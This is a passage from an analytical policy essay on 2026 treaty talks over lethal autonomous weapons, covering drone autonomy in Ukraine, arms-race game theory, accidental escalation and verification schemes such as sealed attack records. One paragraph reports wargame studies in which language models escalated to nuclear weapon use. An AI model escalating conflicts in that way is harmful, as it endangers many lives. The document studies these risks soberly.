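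The seven states that formally proposed a negotiating mandate were more united, but they emphasized different points. New Zealand wanted lasting common obligations that would strengthen compliance with IHL. Mexico said that the remaining disagreements showed which subjects needed rules. Austria, Brazil and Ireland stressed urgency, and Ireland noted that armed forces were increasingly using such systems on the battlefield. Panama wanted specific prohibitions and restrictions to protect the victims of war. Belgium, the seventh, had written a paper on possible ways forward with France, Germany and Singapore, and several other delegations praised the paper.

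The ICRC argued that the old mandate was complete and that the only sensible next step was to create an instrument to contain the elements. Its delegate told the meeting that the mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done", then added several more synonyms and called it an ex-mandate, apparently alluding to Monty Python's dead parrot sketch.

By August, 66 of the CCW's 128 parties, just over half, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). They said so before the group had made its last deletions from the text.

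### The Review Conference of November 2026

Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda on Monday 16 November in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Observers such as the ICRC and campaign groups cannot vote, but they speak, circulate proposals and tell the press what governments are doing. In den Bosch had found them useful enough to hold a separate online consultation for them in January (Acheson, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, 2026).

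Russia had done something similar in November 2024, when it refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers, so states had to meet informally for three days (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Reaching Critical Will reported that the annual meeting a year later skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes. The Review Conference was therefore the first full formal meeting of the parties for some time, and it began with an argument about who could attend.

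States then disagreed about the timetable. According to Løvold, a majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, while about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The table tracks the main proposal through the week, based on Løvold's account of the drafts.

| Draft | What states would do | What they would produce | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | negotiate | a binding protocol by 2028 | rules on autonomous weapons |
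| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | mostly existing law, with new rules "where necessary" |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate | a "framework protocol" | existing law, measures to apply it, and further rules "where appropriate" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus" | "an instrument" | "prohibitions and restrictions" |
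| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus" | "an instrument" | not specified |

During the night, supporters of a treaty gradually gave up their demand for a binding instrument. They first proposed an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then one without that presumption. By 2:00 the draft no longer mentioned binding force. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone within 90 minutes.

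Løvold's employer campaigns for a treaty, and parts of the account rest on what delegates said in the corridors. But the conference president also said publicly that some countries had objected to "negotiate", so the main point does not depend on campaigners. Løvold blames Russia and the United States together in the headline, but all the specific objections in the account of the last night came from Russia. In its September statement, the United States had mentioned "the elaboration of an instrument", which is very close to the wording that states finally adopted. Russia had wanted only a forum for discussion but had to accept an instrument as the goal. The final text may therefore have been closer to the American position than to the Russian one.

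The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised the delegation to negotiate at all. This may have been true or a tactic, and other delegations had no way to check. Schelling observed that a negotiator who cannot make concessions has an advantage over one who can. The other delegations could either accept the Russian wording or leave without a mandate.

### An old verb and an undecided form

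The Swiss foreign ministry and the UN's disarmament chief called the result significant progress, while critics saw a collapse. According to Løvold, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called it an "empty agreement". Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said that governments had put the problem off for two more years, ABC News reported.

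The verb "elaborate" is not new, since states had already used it in 2021 when they told the group to work on possible measures. In September New Zealand, one of the proposal's sponsors, had asked to move "from discussion and elaboration to negotiation", so it regarded elaboration as the stage that was ending. But the group's mandate has moved from measures in 2021 to elements in 2023 and now to an instrument, which is progress, though it took five years.

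The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate is harder to present as progress. The phrase summarised the two-tier approach, and Spain had said in September that everyone welcomed that approach. Delegates can still write prohibitions in 2027, but a government that opposes them can now say that the mandate does not call for any.

The instrument could still become a protocol, a political declaration or a combination of the two. Switzerland said in September that it aimed for a binding instrument but was open to adding politically binding elements, which have no legal force. Norway wanted practical guidelines alongside any legal rules. A combination might let states that reject a treaty accept at least part of the text.

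The experts might again try to write the text first and decide its legal form later. That worked in September because governments such as Türkiye could accept a sentence containing "must" after declaring that it created no new obligation. If the instrument might become a treaty, Türkiye would have to decide whether it could accept that sentence as law. Delegates may therefore find it difficult to finish the wording before they know whether it will be binding.

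## Is military autonomy a zero-sum contest?

In September 2026, governments that opposed a treaty on LAWS gave mostly legal and technical reasons. Those reasons would hardly matter if the following argument were sound, because no treaty could then suit both sides:

1. Autonomy gives a decisive military advantage.
2. The advantage is relative, so a state benefits only by having better autonomous weapons than its rival.
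3. If one state holds back, its rival will exploit it.
4. Common limits therefore cannot benefit both.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if all three premises are true. In the arms matrix, a state does best by arming alone and worst by holding back alone, yet both states prefer mutual restraint to an arms race. The argument also needs the premise that the race itself leaves neither side worse off.

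The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 that makes the same omission. Britain and Russia were each considering a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If both built one, the memorandum's author wrote, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". He still favoured building, because it would be much worse if only Russia had a railway. Jervis points out that the author never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

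The premises are still worth testing because they affect how much each side would lose by accepting a limit and how easily both sides could keep to it.

### What autonomy adds to a drone

A pilot steers a typical small attack drone in Ukraine by radio, watching video from its camera. A jammer drowns out the radio signal with strong noise on the same frequencies. Russian units protect valuable equipment with jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so a drone often loses contact with its pilot just before it arrives. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes software that gets around this. The pilot picks a target from outside the jammer's range, the software locks on to its image, and the drone flies the rest of the way by itself.

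Software can also replace satellite navigation, which both sides jam. The drone works out where it is by comparing the roads and rivers below it with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to 70–80%. If each drone has the same independent chance of hitting, an attacker needs an average of 6.7 drones per hit at 15% and 1.3 at 75%, the midpoints of those ranges. The cheapest version of one Ukrainian guidance module costs $150, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026). If the drone itself costs $500 (an assumed price), adding the module cuts the average cost per hit from about $3,300 to about $870 at these success rates.

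The saving depends heavily on how often pilots succeed without the software. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots do so 30–50% of the time, and GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites a Ukrainian official who gave the same range for manually controlled drones in 2024. At 40%, a hit costs $1,250 without the module, so the module saves just under a third instead of three-quarters. CSIS got its figures from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell these systems. The Strategist reports that not all of the early AI targeting systems were effective and that the industry needs trusted benchmarks to show which work.

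By 2026 the technology was in wide use. The Hornet is an American-made attack drone with a range of over 200 km. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 of them at targets inside Russia in three months, and most of the strikes used AI guidance, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). Nobody has published how many hit. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (RSIS, 2026) reports that analysts counted 130 strikes by drones of this class on Russian supply vehicles in occupied Ukraine in May, but that count covers a different month and different targets, so it can't be used to calculate the Hornets' hit rate.

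RSIS also notes that in May, for the first time in years, Russia lost more territory than it gained. The drones may well have contributed, but Russia had also lost access to the Starlink satellite network earlier in the year, and the effects of the two can't be separated from the timing alone.

Both armies have found ways around jamming besides autonomy. Russia was the first to make large-scale use of drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. Russian guided bombs also became much more accurate in 2026, which researchers attribute to better satellite navigation, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026). Autonomy is clearly useful, but calling it "decisive" is too strong when the alternatives are this good.

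This evidence also does not fully support the argument about LAWS, because most of the measured benefit comes from software that finishes an attack on a target that a person has chosen. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) reports Ukraine's position that a human must make any decision to strike. On the chair's reading of the CCW definition, a drone that attacks only a target its pilot has chosen might not be a LAWS. If so, a treaty could restrict machines that choose their own targets and still leave armies most of the benefit that CSIS measured.

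That division may not last. If the target truck drives away while the drone is out of contact, the pilot cannot choose another target, which is an obvious reason to let the software choose. The Hornet can already detect and attack targets autonomously, according to Rozouvan, and a Ukrainian company told CSIS it was developing drones that would search a zone and attack what they found.

There is less evidence about how well such software chooses targets. The head of Ukraine's military AI centre told The Strategist that one program that analyses battlefield video detects about 70% of enemy equipment, in about 2.2 seconds. He did not say how often it mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, an error that matters more if no one checks the program's results.

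### How much of the advantage is relative

In a battle, one side's gain is usually the other's loss. A truck that reaches the front helps Russia about as much as it hurts Ukraine. Over a longer period, gains and losses stop offsetting each other, because when one side uses a new weapon, the other copies it.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) predicted that no country would keep a lead in autonomy for long, because software is easy to copy and steal. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software, which CSIS thinks has slowed the copying, but new versions of Russia's Geran and Molniya drones now recognise targets and home in on them too. Once both armies have the technology, much of the advantage cancels out, but each side still loses trucks and drivers.

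A common limit could still hurt one side more. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and CSIS describes replacing them with machines as an "existential necessity" for its armed forces, so a ban on both armies would take more from Ukraine. During this war, there is quite possibly no limit on autonomy that both governments would prefer to having none. That would make the conclusion true for one pair of enemies, though for a different reason than the argument gives. The United States and China, which are at peace and would both suffer badly in a war, have much more to gain from limits.

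### When restraint is worth the risk

In 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, described the fear that a rival would exploit a state's restraint. He said the United States would let machines decide to use lethal force only where events moved faster than people could react, such as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines", and that officials would then have to decide how to compete.

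The strength of this fear should depend on what the competitor would gain by arming alone. In the original arms matrix, arming alone is worth 4, more than the 3 that each state gets from mutual restraint. But it could be worth less than mutual restraint, say 2.5, if the weapons caused accidents or ended up with armed groups.

| Arms, with less to gain | Y restrains itself | Y arms |
|---|---|---|
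| **X restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **X arms** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint and mutual arming are now both equilibria, because neither state gains by being the only one to change course. This is an assurance game, which Jervis calls the Stag Hunt after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each would rather have a share of the stag than a rabbit, but a hunter who suspects that someone else will chase a rabbit does better to chase one too.

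Let p be the probability, in X's view, that Y will restrain itself. X expects 3p + 1(1 − p) from restraint and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) from arming. Restraint is at least as good when

$$1 + 2p \ge 2 + 0.5p, \quad \text{that is, when } p \ge \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Suppose each state prefers mutual restraint but thinks there is only a 60% chance that the other will show restraint. Restraint is then worth 2.2 on average and arming 2.3, so both arm, and each ends up with 2 instead of 3. Each government will probably also see the other's arming as confirmation that it was right to be suspicious.

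Trust therefore helps in this game but not in the original one, so a diplomat trying to build confidence between two states needs to know which game the states are playing.

More rivals make the condition harder to meet. If X benefits from restraint only when all its rivals hold back, and each decides independently, X must be about 87% confident (the cube root of 2/3) that each of three rivals will hold back, or 92% confident for each of five. A few unpredictable governments can therefore keep many others armed.

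Confidence can also matter less if the payoffs change. Jervis thought that the cost of being exploited did the most to drive states apart. If S is what a state gets when it alone holds back, and T is what it gets when it alone arms, the required confidence is

$$p^* = \frac{2 - S}{(2 - S) + (3 - T)} \quad \text{for } T < 3 \text{ and } S < 2$$

Raising S from 1 to 1.5 lowers p* from 2/3 to 1/2. A state might raise S with good air defences, or by continuing research so that it could build its own autonomous weapons within months if its rival broke the agreement. Jervis notes that states which can survive being cheated have time to wait and see what others do. Russia adopted AI guidance quickly, which suggests that catching up is feasible, at least when the first attack does not decide the war. But a rival may see half-finished weapons in a laboratory as preparation for an attack.

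### Attack, defence and the security dilemma

Jervis calls this problem the security dilemma. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its trade, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and colonies, so Germany could feel threatened whatever the British intended.

The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell attacking forces from defensive ones. Together, these two variables give four combinations.

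| | Rivals can tell attack from defence | Rivals cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence has the advantage** | States can protect themselves without alarming anyone. | States alarm one another but can afford to respond calmly. |
| **Attack has the advantage** | A build-up gives some warning, though even peaceful states may want attacking weapons. | Each state has reason to fear the others and to strike first. |

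Drones do not fit neatly in either row, because the defender has the advantage at a guarded site but the attacker has it across a large country. Ukrainian officers told researchers from RUSI, a British defence institute, that only about 10% of their strike drones reach well-defended targets, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. If each drone has an independent 10% chance, Ukraine needs 22 of them for a 90% chance that at least one arrives. But Russia has far too many refineries, depots and roads to defend them all, and Ukraine has become better at finding the unprotected ones.

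The balance also changes over time. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine was shooting down 55% of Russia's jet-powered drones by September 2026, but that Russia was planning to spend $12 billion on making more. That planned spending is roughly what one would have predicted from the 1903 memorandum.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) presents a model in which states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst somewhere between that and a large advantage for attack. This contradicts the usual assumption that states are worse off the greater the advantage of attack. If the model is right, the mixed balance that drones have produced could be worse for states than one that strongly favours attack.

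It is even harder to tell attack from defence. Ukraine's newest interceptors, which ram or blow up incoming drones, use AI for the final approach just as attack drones do. Someone who saw only the guidance software might not know which purpose it served. The company that makes the Hornet also makes a system for stopping drones.

A weapon's range and mobility are better guides than its software to whether it can be used for attack. A Hornet can threaten a city 200 km away, but an automatic gun fixed beside a power station cannot. (Even a fixed gun might support an attack by protecting the airfield from which it is launched.) A treaty that allowed autonomous air defence at fixed sites but restricted long-range machines that choose their own targets would move states towards the top left of the table. It would also protect the use of autonomy that is easiest to justify, since nobody has time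 to consider each incoming missile.

### Accidents that neither side wants

The strongest common interest of two rivals is avoiding a war that neither chose. Altmann and Sauer describe how autonomous weapons could start one. In their scenario, two countries in a crisis have swarms of armed drones close to each other, and each swarm must react to an attack within a fraction of a second or risk destruction. A sensor on one side mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, its software fires in response, and the other swarm fires back.

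During the Cold War, early-warning systems mistook sunlight for missiles, but officers had between ten minutes and several hours to check. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped cause a sudden crash on the New York Stock Exchange, and automatic "circuit breakers" halted it. Two hostile armies have no common authority that can stop them both at once, as a stock exchange can stop all its traders.

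Careful testing by each side would not solve the problem, because an army cannot test how its swarm will interact with the enemy's. Rivals therefore have a common interest in predictable machines, and the loss of predictability from the GGE's September text might have hurt its opponents as well as its supporters. Armies already have a selfish reason to want predictability, because an unpredictable swarm could destroy their own forces before anyone could intervene.

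The political scientist Michael Horowitz examined the same danger in a 2019 article, which he presents in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. Fighting at machine speed can make a country win faster, but also lose faster, as he explained in NTI's *Risky Business*. A government that expects to lose within hours if it waits has a reason to attack first, even if it prefers peace. Altmann and Sauer add that swarms would be cheap and hard to stop and would pose no risk to the attacker's soldiers, which makes a surprise attack more tempting. They think these pressures arise mainly between opponents who both have such weapons.

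Researchers lack real cases, so they have turned to wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes one run by RAND, an American research institute. The players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and could set the systems' level of autonomy. They changed that level during the conflict to show resolve, and the speed of the systems then led to unintended escalation.

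This kind of signal can lead to unintended fire. Suppose a country switches its coastal defences to automatic to convince an enemy that it will fight. The signal is credible because the government has given up some control. But if a stray drone then crosses the line, the defences will fire even though the government did not intend it, and the government will have to explain the mistake.

RAND called its study exploratory, and a single game can show only that such a chain of events is possible, not how likely it is or whether the same players would have blundered into war if their ships had been crewed. League and Dawson, two analysts at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, point out that wargames give players a strong, unrealistic bias towards action.

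In early 2023 CSIS used a more careful design, running crisis games as a randomised trial that varied what players knew about a rival great power's use of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that differences in AI capability had no observable effect on the players' strategies. This weakens the idea that fear of a rival's AI makes leaders reckless. It has little bearing on the accident in the RAND game, which happened because the machines acted fast, not because anyone had changed strategy.

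More recent games replace the human players with language models. In one set of simulations by Kenneth Payne, the models used tactical nuclear weapons 95% of the time. By contrast, the models in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) avoided war in a border dispute, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. They turned to nuclear war only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in other ways, so they do not claim to know the cause. These experiments are about machines that advise or replace leaders. They do not test for errors that involve no strategy, such as a drone mistaking the sun for a rocket.

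The evidence shows that unintended escalation is a serious possibility, but not how likely it is. Even a small probability may matter a lot when the rivals have nuclear weapons. If an accident would lower both states' payoffs in the arms matrix by 1,000, an extra 0.1% chance of one would lower their expected payoffs by 1 each, enough to cancel the difference between mutual restraint and mutual arming.

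### Armed groups and the cost of racing

Rivals also have a common interest in keeping autonomous weapons from armed groups. A crude one can be built with a drone, a camera and software, whereas a nuclear bomb takes uranium, centrifuges and a government's resources. Altmann and Sauer noted that Hamas, Hizbullah and Islamic State were already using armed drones in 2017. The skill required has fallen since then. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to operate drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

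A treaty among states would only partly keep autonomous weapons from terrorist groups. Cameras and image-recognition software would still be on sale, and a terrorist group could use them to build a crude weapon, since it doesn't need one that reliably spares civilians. But such groups would probably get better systems from states' stocks, through theft, sale or capture, and those stocks would be smaller if states built fewer.

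Saving money may give states at peace a reason to agree to limits on autonomous weapons, since neither would have to pay for the next generation of swarms and interceptors. In a war, such limits can raise costs. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation lets Ukrainian units use one or two drones on a target instead of eight or nine, so a ban on this software would leave both armies buying more drones to do the same damage. A treaty meant to save money would have to limit the number of weapons as well as what they can do, and the CCW talks have not been about numbers.

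Sauer (2021) concludes in *Stepping back from the brink* that the strategic and ethical risks of unregulated autonomy outweigh its military benefits. This judgement is about states as a whole, and a government losing a war may reasonably weigh those risks and benefits differently.

### Racing with a dangerous technology

Competition may also lead states to use a weapon before it is safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this as a race between teams to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses how much of its capability to sacrifice for safety, and the team with the most capability left wins. The less the winner sacrificed, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster that harms everyone. Surprisingly, the teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities than when they know only their own.

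Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. State i has capability xᵢ and chooses a level of safety sᵢ between 0 and 1. Its performance is kᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ, and its chance of beating state j is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}$$

The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss, and as m grows, even a tiny lead becomes enough to win. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability sᵢ and otherwise causes a disaster. A state's expected payoff is

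$$s_i P_i + (1 - \eta)\, s_j P_j$$

A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η measures enmity. At η = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for the state as a disaster.

If two states know they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2/(mη), capped at 1. The table shows this result for three cases. It also includes a fourth case, in which one state is so far ahead that it could be perfectly safe and still match a rival that took no precautions.

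| Capabilities, known to both | Decisiveness (m) | Enmity (η) | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0% |
| Equal | 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 20% |
| Equal | 5 | 1 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 60% |
| One state ahead by 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.98 and 0.25 | 17% |

Information about a rival can therefore raise or lower the risk for everyone, because states cut corners when they learn that they are close and have less reason to do so when they learn that they are far apart. Einstein had urged the United States to study the atomic bomb, but he later said that he would have done nothing to support it if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found openness dangerous because they assumed the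 most decisive race possible.

In the last row, the state that is behind takes almost all of the risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, studies this case and finds that a state that is behind will wait until it has caught up to use a risky technology, provided that it is not very capable or its rivals are only moderately hostile. Between bitter enemies, a wide gap can increase the danger.

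These models fit some autonomous weapons better than others. They assume one prize, one winner and a disaster that harms everyone, which might describe a race to build swarms that could find and destroy another country's nuclear submarines. They fit the contest over drone guidance in Ukraine less well, because there is no point at which one side has won it and a faulty drone mostly harms the people near it. Leads there have also been short, which suggests a low m. If the same is true of autonomous weapons elsewhere, governments could tell one another more about what they have built without making the race much more dangerous, though they would still need some reason to believe what they were told.

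## Whether compliance can be checked

Two rivals that would both gain from holding back may still fail to agree if neither can tell whether the other is arming in secret. How much this matters depends on how long cheating would go unnoticed.

### The cost of finding out late

Suppose X and Y play the arms matrix once a year and have agreed to restrain themselves, so each gets 3 a year. If X secretly arms, it gets 4 a year until Y finds out. Y then arms too, permanently, and both get 2. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that X gives to next year compared with this year. If Y takes n years to find out, X does better to keep its word as long as

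$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge \frac{4(1-\delta^n)}{1-\delta} + \frac{2\delta^n}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, when } \delta^n \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The left side is the value of permanent restraint, and the right side is the value of n years of cheating followed by an arms race. If Y finds out after one year, δ has to be at least 0.50. The minimum rises to 0.87 if Y takes five years and 0.93 if it takes ten.

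Restraint can hold even if Y isn't certain to catch X. If Y has the same chance q of catching X each year, restraint holds when q is at least (1 − δ)/δ. With a δ of 0.9, that minimum is about 11% a year.

But Y also has to act on what it finds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the arms control process. If Y had a 30% chance of detecting a violation each year but responded only one time in three, X's annual risk of punishment would be 10%, and X would gain by cheating. The calculation also assumes that Y can still respond, which it might not be able to do if X could win a war in a day with its secret weapons.

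Inspection can help even when nobody is tempted to cheat. In the assurance game, inspecting the other side's arsenal might give each state the confidence to hold back.

### When inspection helps an attacker

A state could remove its rival's fear of cheating by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often refuse because of what else the inspectors would learn. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles may also see where the guards stand and how thick the walls are. For an agreement to last, inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions, and the two sides keep arming even though an agreement would benefit them both.

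Their model makes the first requirement exact. In each period, a state that is secretly arming has a chance λ of finishing, and its rival has a chance τ of noticing an unfinished effort. The state keeps its word if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,s \ge \delta\lambda a - c$$

Here s is the surplus that the agreement creates, which the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. The state's gain from having the weapons, compared with being punished, is a, and c is the cost of one period's work on them. (The model assumes that finished weapons come to light at once, so the reward ends then too.)

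With δ = 0.9, s = 2, a = 5 and c = 0.1, the rival needs a 31% chance of noticing if λ is 0.2 and a 56% chance if λ is 0.3. Once λ exceeds about 0.42, even certain detection is not enough, because the state too often finishes before anyone can react. Coe and Vaynman assume that λ is small, which is reasonable for battleships but much less so for a software update.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could check compliance with the naval treaties without inspections. Limits on air forces would have required inspectors, because factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because its military stocks had run low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspectors would expose the "bareness of the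 cupboard".

In Iraq, the same problem contributed to a war. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security service that had concealed the programmes, but that service also protected his life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

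The United States and the Soviet Union solved this problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. Negotiators settled for narrower inspections, and American officials devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory. It could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

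The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but three settings are a small sample, and few records exist of what Soviet leaders said to one another. What governments say about inspection is also unreliable evidence of their motives. Altmann (2024) notes in *Verification Is Possible* that opponents of arms control have sometimes used the difficulty of verification as a pretext.

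### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties of a technology to explain why the conflict between openness and security is worse for some weapons than for others. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones. A warship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, whereas a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is on every military base, inspectors who are allowed to examine it will also learn about every base.

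They classified 24 weapons technologies and compared the results with the history of arms control. Some technologies changed category over time, so there are 29 cases in all. The table gives examples.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military uses are easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
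| **Military uses are hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 and drones since 2006: almost no agreements |

The only agreement in the bottom right group is the ban on biological weapons, which has serious verification problems.

The pattern is striking, but the authors classified the technologies themselves, and the groups are small, with two cases in the top left and five in the bottom right. Some of the failures might have happened anyway. Motor vehicles are in the bottom right group, for example, and a treaty against army trucks would have had few supporters even if compliance had been easy to check.

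The two studies share an author but give different explanations for why the superpowers limited missiles in 1972 after failing to agree on a missile freeze in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think it mattered more that military missiles had moved into underground silos and no longer looked like space rockets. Since both changes happened in the same few years, this case can't show which mattered more. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary.

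Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to fail because it is widely used and hard to tell from civilian AI. The second reason needs adjusting for autonomous weapons, since an inspector would have to tell permitted weapons from forbidden ones, and both are military.

### A weapon whose autonomy is a setting

A drone could have two modes. In manual mode, it would send video to a pilot and wait for permission to attack. In automatic mode, it would attack anything its software identified as a military vehicle. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that autonomy may be "just a setting" on a weapon like this.

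Before the drone is used, an inspector could examine its camera, processor and warhead. If it has no chip designed for AI, it probably cannot choose targets, but even with such a chip it might only steer itself to a target the pilot has already picked. Inspecting the software would reveal more, but Altmann thinks armies would regard that as far too intrusive. They could also install a different version of the software as soon as the inspector left.

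A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check than a ban on only autonomous ones, because an inspector can see a bomb bay or a gun mount. But around 40 countries already had armed drones in 2024 and are unlikely to give them up. Controls on large data centres would not solve the problem either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out ways to check rules on large-scale AI but acknowledges that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

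During an attack, the drones' reaction speed and numbers can reveal that they are operating automatically. If a drone turns towards a truck a tenth of a second after the truck appears, no pilot made that decision. Hundreds of drones that adapt to events together are unlikely to have a pilot each, though a mass of drones on pre-programmed routes might look similar from a distance. The side under attack is usually best placed to observe this behaviour, but it has a reason to lie about what it saw.

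Investigators may recover a drone's wreckage after an attack. If the drone had no means of receiving commands, it must have flown by itself, although someone may have sent it to fixed coordinates. If it had both piloted and autonomous modes, the hardware shows only that it could have attacked without a pilot. A surviving flight log might show which mode it was in, but military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

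### Sealed records of attacks

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to avoid inspecting the setting at all. A treaty would require a person to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, and each state would keep proof. Altmann's later version works as follows:

1. The control station records the video that the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander.
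2. A computer turns this record into a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed a single bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. The state keeps the record, and an international organisation collects the hash and the time of the attack.
4. Months later, the organisation asks for the records of some attacks, chosen at random or because they look suspicious. It computes each hash again and checks that it matches.

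The weapon keeps a parallel record, so that inspectors can check that the operator's command came before the shot.

The delay protects military secrets because the information in a record is old by the time anyone outside the army sees it. Random checks can also catch repeated cheating without examining every record. If an army carries out 1,000 attacks, 20 of them illegally autonomous, and the organisation asks for 100 records at random, it has an 88% chance of picking at least one of the 20. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armies already record their remote-controlled attacks.

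A matching hash proves that nobody changed the record after sealing it, but not that the original record was accurate. An operator might approve every target the software suggests without really looking, and the video would still show a hand pressing a button. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to identify targets without relying on the machine's assessment, which is much stricter than anything the GGE has agreed. An army might also keep some drones off the register, leaving no hash to check.

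The scheme works worst when communications are jammed, which is also when autonomy is most useful. A drone that explodes on impact has to send its data to the control station beforehand, and jamming near the target may cut the connection. If the pilot chose a truck before losing contact, the station would have a record of that choice, but not of whether the drone then switched to a different truck.

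Altmann expects a delay of months, probably not much more than a year. By the earlier calculation, a one-year delay is short enough for a government that gives next year at least half the weight of this one. But a government that expects to lose a war within months may not care what inspectors discover later.

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS called for a much weaker check, "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that might have broken IHL. If a drone hit an ambulance, the army that launched it would investigate itself. Such an investigation could help an army that wants to obey the law, but a rival would have little reason to believe the findings.

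### Limits that outsiders can see

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies like AI, states might do better to regulate observable behavior than possession. But other states would then detect a violation only after the damage was done.

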